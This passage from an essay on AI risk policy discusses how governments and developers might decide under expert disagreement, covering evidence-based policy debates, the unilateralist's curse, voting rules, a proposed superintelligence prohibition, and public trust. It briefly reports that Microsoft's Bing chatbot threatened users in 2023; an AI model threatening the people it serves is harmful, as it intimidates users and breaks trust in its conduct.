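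Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when restrictions burden some people more than others, as restrictions on AI development would burden people who use openly released models. They want governments to reject such restrictions and choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This approach favours resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from many kinds of damage without having to forecast any one of them.

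The best reply to the essay is a reader's comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Even if it refuses to use a probability, a government that permits AI development is acting as though the risk were low enough to be worth taking. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers first. That is a reasonable principle for how a government treats its citizens, but it is harder to apply when the people who develop AI impose the risk on everyone else.

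Their criticism is strongest against rules like the 10% limit, where a small change in method reverses the result. It is a weaker objection to using estimates to check whether a decision depends on the risk at all. Even their own proposal needs estimates for this purpose, since a policy that fits "a range of possible estimates" requires someone to decide which estimates to include.

### When more evidence becomes a reason to wait

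*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes what the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in weak or badly aimed rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a demand for strong evidence can become a permanent reason for inaction. It cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

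They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and others leave no trace until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights, for example, helped engineers disregard warnings before the tenth. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the absence of an AI catastrophe as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, since evidence would also be lacking if there were no danger.

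Casper and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by separating two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and they concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone these. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, commission outside risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce more evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part, and Britain only one.

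Critics object that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of it. Critics also fear that information gathered this way will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. More troubling, process rules could become another way to put off a decision, as reports accumulate and nobody says what finding would be enough to act on. An authority can guard against this by attaching a trigger or a review date to each reporting rule.

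The two papers disagree mainly about substantive limits on AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to increase the risk. The papers are closer on process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and many of the 15 measures would be useful even if extinction were impossible.

### Cheap precautions

Some precautions are worth taking even at the sceptics' estimates. If a measure removes a tenth of a 0.12% risk of extinction, it saves about 960,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today. An authority that would take the measure at a risk of 0.12% doesn't need to know whether the true risk is 20%. But the lowest estimate in the sceptical group was 0.0001%, at which the same measure would save 800 lives, so its cost has to be low enough to justify it at the estimates of the sceptics whom the authority wants to convince. Measures with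 other benefits are easier to defend. Fixing security flaws also protects customers' data, and incident reports help with ordinary accidents, so both could pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test that a measure be useful even if the risk is nearly zero.

| Decision | What it depends on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work that reduces the risk | The average, if the work is equally effective under each camp's theory | The benefit is proportional to the risk |
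| Fund work that measures the risk | The shape of opinion, and the threshold for action | An answer has value only if it could change a decision in time |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next | The average chance of a flaw, and what the wait could reveal or repair | A wait that brings neither news nor repairs only postpones the risk |
| Adopt an if-then trigger | Why people disagree, and whether they accept the same test | The rule suits camps that differ over whether a capability will appear, but not over what it would mean |
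| Set a numerical risk limit | The average, with the share of experts above the limit as a check | The average measures expected harm, and a conflict between the two shows where study might help |
| Require registration, outside assessment and incident reports | Mainly how little is known | The rules cost little and produce evidence for later decisions |
| Take cheap precautions | Neither the average nor the shape | They are worth their cost even at the sceptics' estimates |

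## Choices that depend on many actors: release, agreements and consent

No single authority controls AI development worldwide. Several companies and governments can each build or release a powerful system. If each acts on its own estimate of the risk, a single optimistic actor can expose everyone to it.

Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous technology, and each will do so if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 20%. If all five estimate 50%, nobody releases it. If each instead has an independent and equal chance of estimating 5% or 95%, the chance that all five hold back is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 97%. The expected average estimate is 50% in both cases.

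### The most optimistic developer decides

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people each estimate how much an action would help or harm the world, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. Everyone's estimate contains a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one of N people acts is

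1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, one person acts by mistake 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so 58% of the time. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The mistakes happen because the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same.

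The unilateralist's curse can arise without two opposing camps. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean risk estimate was 16.2%, but at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. If five developers each held the estimate of a randomly chosen respondent and acted whenever it was below 10%, the chance that at least one would act is about 97% or higher. If they had instead acted only when the survey mean was below 10%, none would have acted. Polarization also doesn't always lead to the curse, because if the two camps' estimates were 25% and 75%, no developer with a 20% threshold would act.

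Real developers' views are correlated, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all five always belonged to the same camp, the chance of a release would fall from 97% to 50%. But optimists are more likely to become developers, because someone who expects catastrophe has less reason to start an AI company, unless they hope to make the technology safer. If each developer had an 80% chance of coming from the 5% camp, the chance of a release would be 80% even if all five always shared one view.

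Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a related division inside companies. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives didn't understand how severe the risks were. The article gives no probabilities, and because a reporter's sources are not a random sample, it can't show how many employees hold each view. But it illustrates why the average opinion within a company may not matter. The people in charge make the decision, and if one company holds back, the other can still go ahead.

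Employees are also debating whether to restrict future models to internal use. That wouldn't remove the danger from the company's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule that covers only public release would therefore leave some of the risk under each developer's control.

### Votes, vetoes and pooled estimates

Developers could instead agree to decide jointly. The table shows how often five developers would go ahead under different rules if the risk limit is 20% and each developer's view is drawn independently from the two camps.

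| Rule | Everyone at 50% | 5% and 95% camps |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 0% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds must be below the limit | 0% | 19% |
| Arithmetic mean must be below the limit | 0% | 3% |
| Any developer can veto | 0% | 3% |

The arithmetic mean works like a veto here, because a single estimate of 95% raises the average of the five to at least 23%. If the low camp is right, both rules nearly always block a technology that would probably have been safe. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, where the most pessimistic person decides. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

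The best rule depends on how much the developers' views reveal about the truth. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being in the right camp. If each developer decides alone and the high camp is right, someone wrongly goes ahead 83% of the time. If each has a veto and the low camp is right, they wrongly hold back 83% of the time. A majority vote is wrong 16% of the time in either case. But a bare majority may not be enough when the stakes are high. If the camps were equally likely to be right before the vote, a 3–2 vote to go ahead leaves the risk at 32%, still above the limit. A 4–1 vote lowers it to 12%, so these developers should require four votes to go ahead.

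Developers can also reduce the problem without communicating, by asking what it would mean if their own decision were decisive. A developer in the low camp makes a difference only if the other four hold back, which means that all four say 95%. The average of the five estimates is then 77%, so a developer who considers the others equally credible should hold back too. In a version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, where the true values also follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a person in a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and a person in a group of four only on an estimate above 1. But many developers might not consider their rivals equally credible. In the debate study, the sceptics' estimates barely changed even though they knew what the concerned group thought.

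A national licensing authority can make one decision for all the developers in its country, but between countries the most permissive regulator may decide for everyone. Scientists have sometimes coordinated without a law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975, but those scientists did not have to persuade rival companies to give up revenue.

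Any vote also requires deciding who takes part. If only people who can build the technology vote, the result favours optimists, because the vote leaves out people who could have built it but chose not to after judging it dangerous. A wider vote could include everyone with relevant knowledge, or everyone the decision affects. There is also an argument for excluding a developer who intends to go ahead whatever the result, since that developer, unlike the other voters, isn't giving up any freedom to act.

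The main objection is that people acting alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, whose urn problem appeared earlier, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most others with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. The objection is stronger for whistleblowing than for releasing an AI system that nobody could withdraw. Rules against unilateral releases shouldn't prevent employees from warning the public about one.

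### Waiting for scientific consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

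The statement doesn't define a broad consensus or an acceptable risk. The table assumes that the prohibition ends when at least 90% of experts put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or less.

| Panel | Mean | Share at 5% or less | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 50% | 50% | 0% | Stays |
| Half at 5%, half at 95% | 50% | 50% | Stays |
| Everyone at 5% | 5% | 100% | Ends |
| Nineteen people at 1%, one at 81% | 5% | 95% | Ends |
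| 80% of members at 1%, 20% at 21% | 5% | 80% | Stays |

The last three panels have the same mean but different results. Under this rule, any group larger than a tenth of the panel has a veto, while a smaller group has none, however high its estimates. The result also depends on the risk limit. Many people would say that experts who agree on a 5% chance of extinction agree that the technology is unsafe. If the limit were 1%, the prohibition would remain for the panel where everyone says 5% but still end for the panel with one dissenter at 81%.

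The rule reasonably treats the first two panels alike, since neither has established that the technology is safe. But the prohibition would probably last longer for the divided panel. To lower everyone's estimate from 50% to 5%, a finding would have to be 19 times as likely if the technology is safe as if it isn't, compared with 361 times as likely to lower an estimate from 95% to 5%.

The best argument for such a condition is that people who want to build superintelligence should have to show that it is safe, because a mistake could be permanent. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction, and says it is not a ban in the usual sense. A consensus rule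 would also stop the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, if governments could enforce it.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the prohibition futile and potentially dangerous. It would be futile if some developers ignored it, and could be dangerous if they were less careful than those who obeyed. Experts might also never reach a consensus, since the two sides of the AI debate barely moved after months of argument. Some could withhold agreement for reasons unrelated to safety, and others could join a majority just to avoid standing out. If the prohibition covered too many experiments, researchers might be unable to produce the evidence needed to end it. A workable version would have to specify who counts as an expert, what share must agree and which safety tests remain legal.

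### Agreement for different reasons

Opposing camps sometimes support the same policy, but may do so because of contradictory beliefs. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a bridge between a poor country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. Others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside decision-maker no reason to build the bridge.

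Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the point with a duel. Each of two men values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85%, both expect a gain of 0.10 and want to fight. But their chances can't both be 85%, and if each has an even chance, the expected result for each is a loss of 2.

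The same thing could happen with AI policy. Suppose Ana wants AI to develop quickly and Ben wants it to develop slowly. Their government proposes to merge the country's AI companies into one national project. Ana thinks the merger has an 80% chance of speeding up development, while Ben thinks it has an 80% chance of slowing it down. If each gains 1 from the speed they want and loses 1 from the other, both expect to gain 0.6. But the merger can't have both effects, so one of them is supporting a policy that would leave them worse off. A survey that found unanimous support would therefore be a poor reason to go ahead.

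Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates such cases from more useful agreements. Everyone must support the policy, and there must be a single set of beliefs under which everyone would support it. The duel fails because no probability of winning makes it worthwhile for both men. The merger fails because any probability that gives Ana an expected gain gives Ben an expected loss. A rule requiring developers to report accidents can pass, because a sceptic who supports it to reduce ordinary failures and a concerned person who supports it to get early warning of a catastrophe may each still want it after adopting the other's estimate of the risk.

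Mongin is stricter. One possible fix he considers is to let unanimous preferences bind a decision-maker only if people also agree on the relevant probabilities and values. But he finds that even agreement on probabilities can mislead. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white balls, so the total is certainly even. Yet the arithmetic and geometric means of their estimates are both 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this "complementary ignorance". This problem is a reason to ask experts what evidence they have, even when their estimates match.

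In November 2025 two prominent teams on opposite sides of the AI debate published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The authors of *AI 2027*, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. The teams agreed that

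- developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits
- whistleblowers and independent researchers need stronger protection
- governments should build the expertise to follow AI development
- current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

Most of this agreement should pass the less strict test. For example, the *AI 2027* team expects automated research to cause an explosion in AI capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world bottlenecks to prevent one, but outside scrutiny would be useful in either case, to detect an explosion or to expose more ordinary failures. The agreement on AI control of critical systems may be less durable, because the *AI 2027* team thinks it might one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems that people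 have rigorously shown to be safe.

Agreement between opponents also doesn't make their forecasts accurate. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which makes that forecast look far too cautious.

The common ground doesn't extend to slowing AI down. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that members of the *AI 2027* team proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and partly by making companies more transparent. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of the transparency but oppose restrictions on development. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why a middle ground between the two world views is hard to find. Governments can still adopt the measures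 that both teams want without first deciding how fast AI will advance.

### Whether a favourable average is enough

Suppose a project is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, and 80% of informed people put the risk at 1% while the rest put it at 21%. The mean is 5%, so someone who decides by expected value should go ahead. This calculation already includes the worried fifth, whose estimates raise the mean from 1% to 5%. But a catastrophe would kill them too, and they might reasonably say that nobody should impose such a risk on them without their consent.

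*The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of the superintelligence statement, similarly argues that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Averaging a group's estimates leaves out this objection, because it treats them only as evidence about the risk. The objection would be much weaker if the people taking the risk had volunteered and also received the benefits.

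Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over roads, vaccines and power stations. Stopping AI would also affect people without their consent, including patients who might have benefited from new medicines, so consent isn't a simple test that favours one side. A more practical demand is a fair public decision in which the people at risk have a say, with a higher standard for harms that nobody could reverse or compensate for. How much higher that standard should be depends on values, so better risk estimates wouldn't settle it.

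Experts can't give this consent on the public's behalf. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI. Experts rated risk at 19.3% on average, and the public rated it at 34.7%. For usefulness, the averages were 15.3% among experts and −5.2% among the public. People in both groups who saw more risk tended to judge AI less favourably overall, but the correlation was stronger among the public (−0.75) than among experts (−0.42). Some of the gap may reflect experts' knowledge, and some may exist because people who like AI are more likely to study it.

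American opinion seems far from the "strong public buy-in" that the statement requires. Hardin reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't establish that, since some of the 95% may have had no opinion or wanted fast development with more rules.

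### What people conclude when experts conflict

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of psychological research on public reactions to uncertainty and conflict, describes a study of a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People tended to trust the source less when half the experts said that studies showed a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that there was uncertainty. Similarly, in the insurance experiments, some insurers reacted worse to conflict than to a shared range. But the review also found that reactions depend on the topic. Uncertainty about the health effects of dioxin, a possible carcinogen, increased trust in scientists, while conflicting stories about returning wolves to the wild reduced it.

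Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with a total of 38,947 participants. Presenting disagreement or conflict never had a positive effect, and it accounted for most of the harmful effects on belief or credibility. Uncertainty expressed as a numerical range or probability had only positive effects or none.

Later evidence weakens that contrast. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations. Numerical uncertainty had a similar effect (0.15), and neither affected credibility. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.12 standard deviations moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 45th.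 A government therefore has little reason to fear that reporting expert disagreement honestly will destroy public trust.

Hiding uncertainty can damage trust more than admitting it. In the randomized trial reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, some people read a confident government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines and others read one that admitted uncertainty. Both groups trusted the government's representative equally at first. After both read conflicting information, trust fell further among those who had read the confident version, to about a third of a standard deviation below the other group's. Announcing that experts agree about AI risk would probably cause a similar reaction, because the public can easily find prominent experts who disagree.

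People also consider who is disagreeing. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated a scientist's trustworthiness at 5.83 on average when an expert on the subject disagreed and 6.54 when the dissenter's expertise was unrelated. They rated the scientist as slightly more trustworthy when the dissenter had a vested interest. Only participants with greater scientific literacy responded to these differences. AI companies profit from the technology and some of their critics work for groups that campaign against it, so people on either side may dismiss the other's experts. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence.

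*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial uses of AI. A false claim of consensus could also win support, so it is more important to describe expert opinion accurately.

Descriptions of expert opinion are less likely to be misread if they use numbers instead of words. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people interpret "most" or "a majority" of scientists as around 60%, even when the writer means 90% or more. A public statement on AI risk could instead say that in the 2023 survey about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% or less, while about a quarter put it at roughly 20% or more. This is hardly longer than giving the average, and it shows readers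 how much experts differ.
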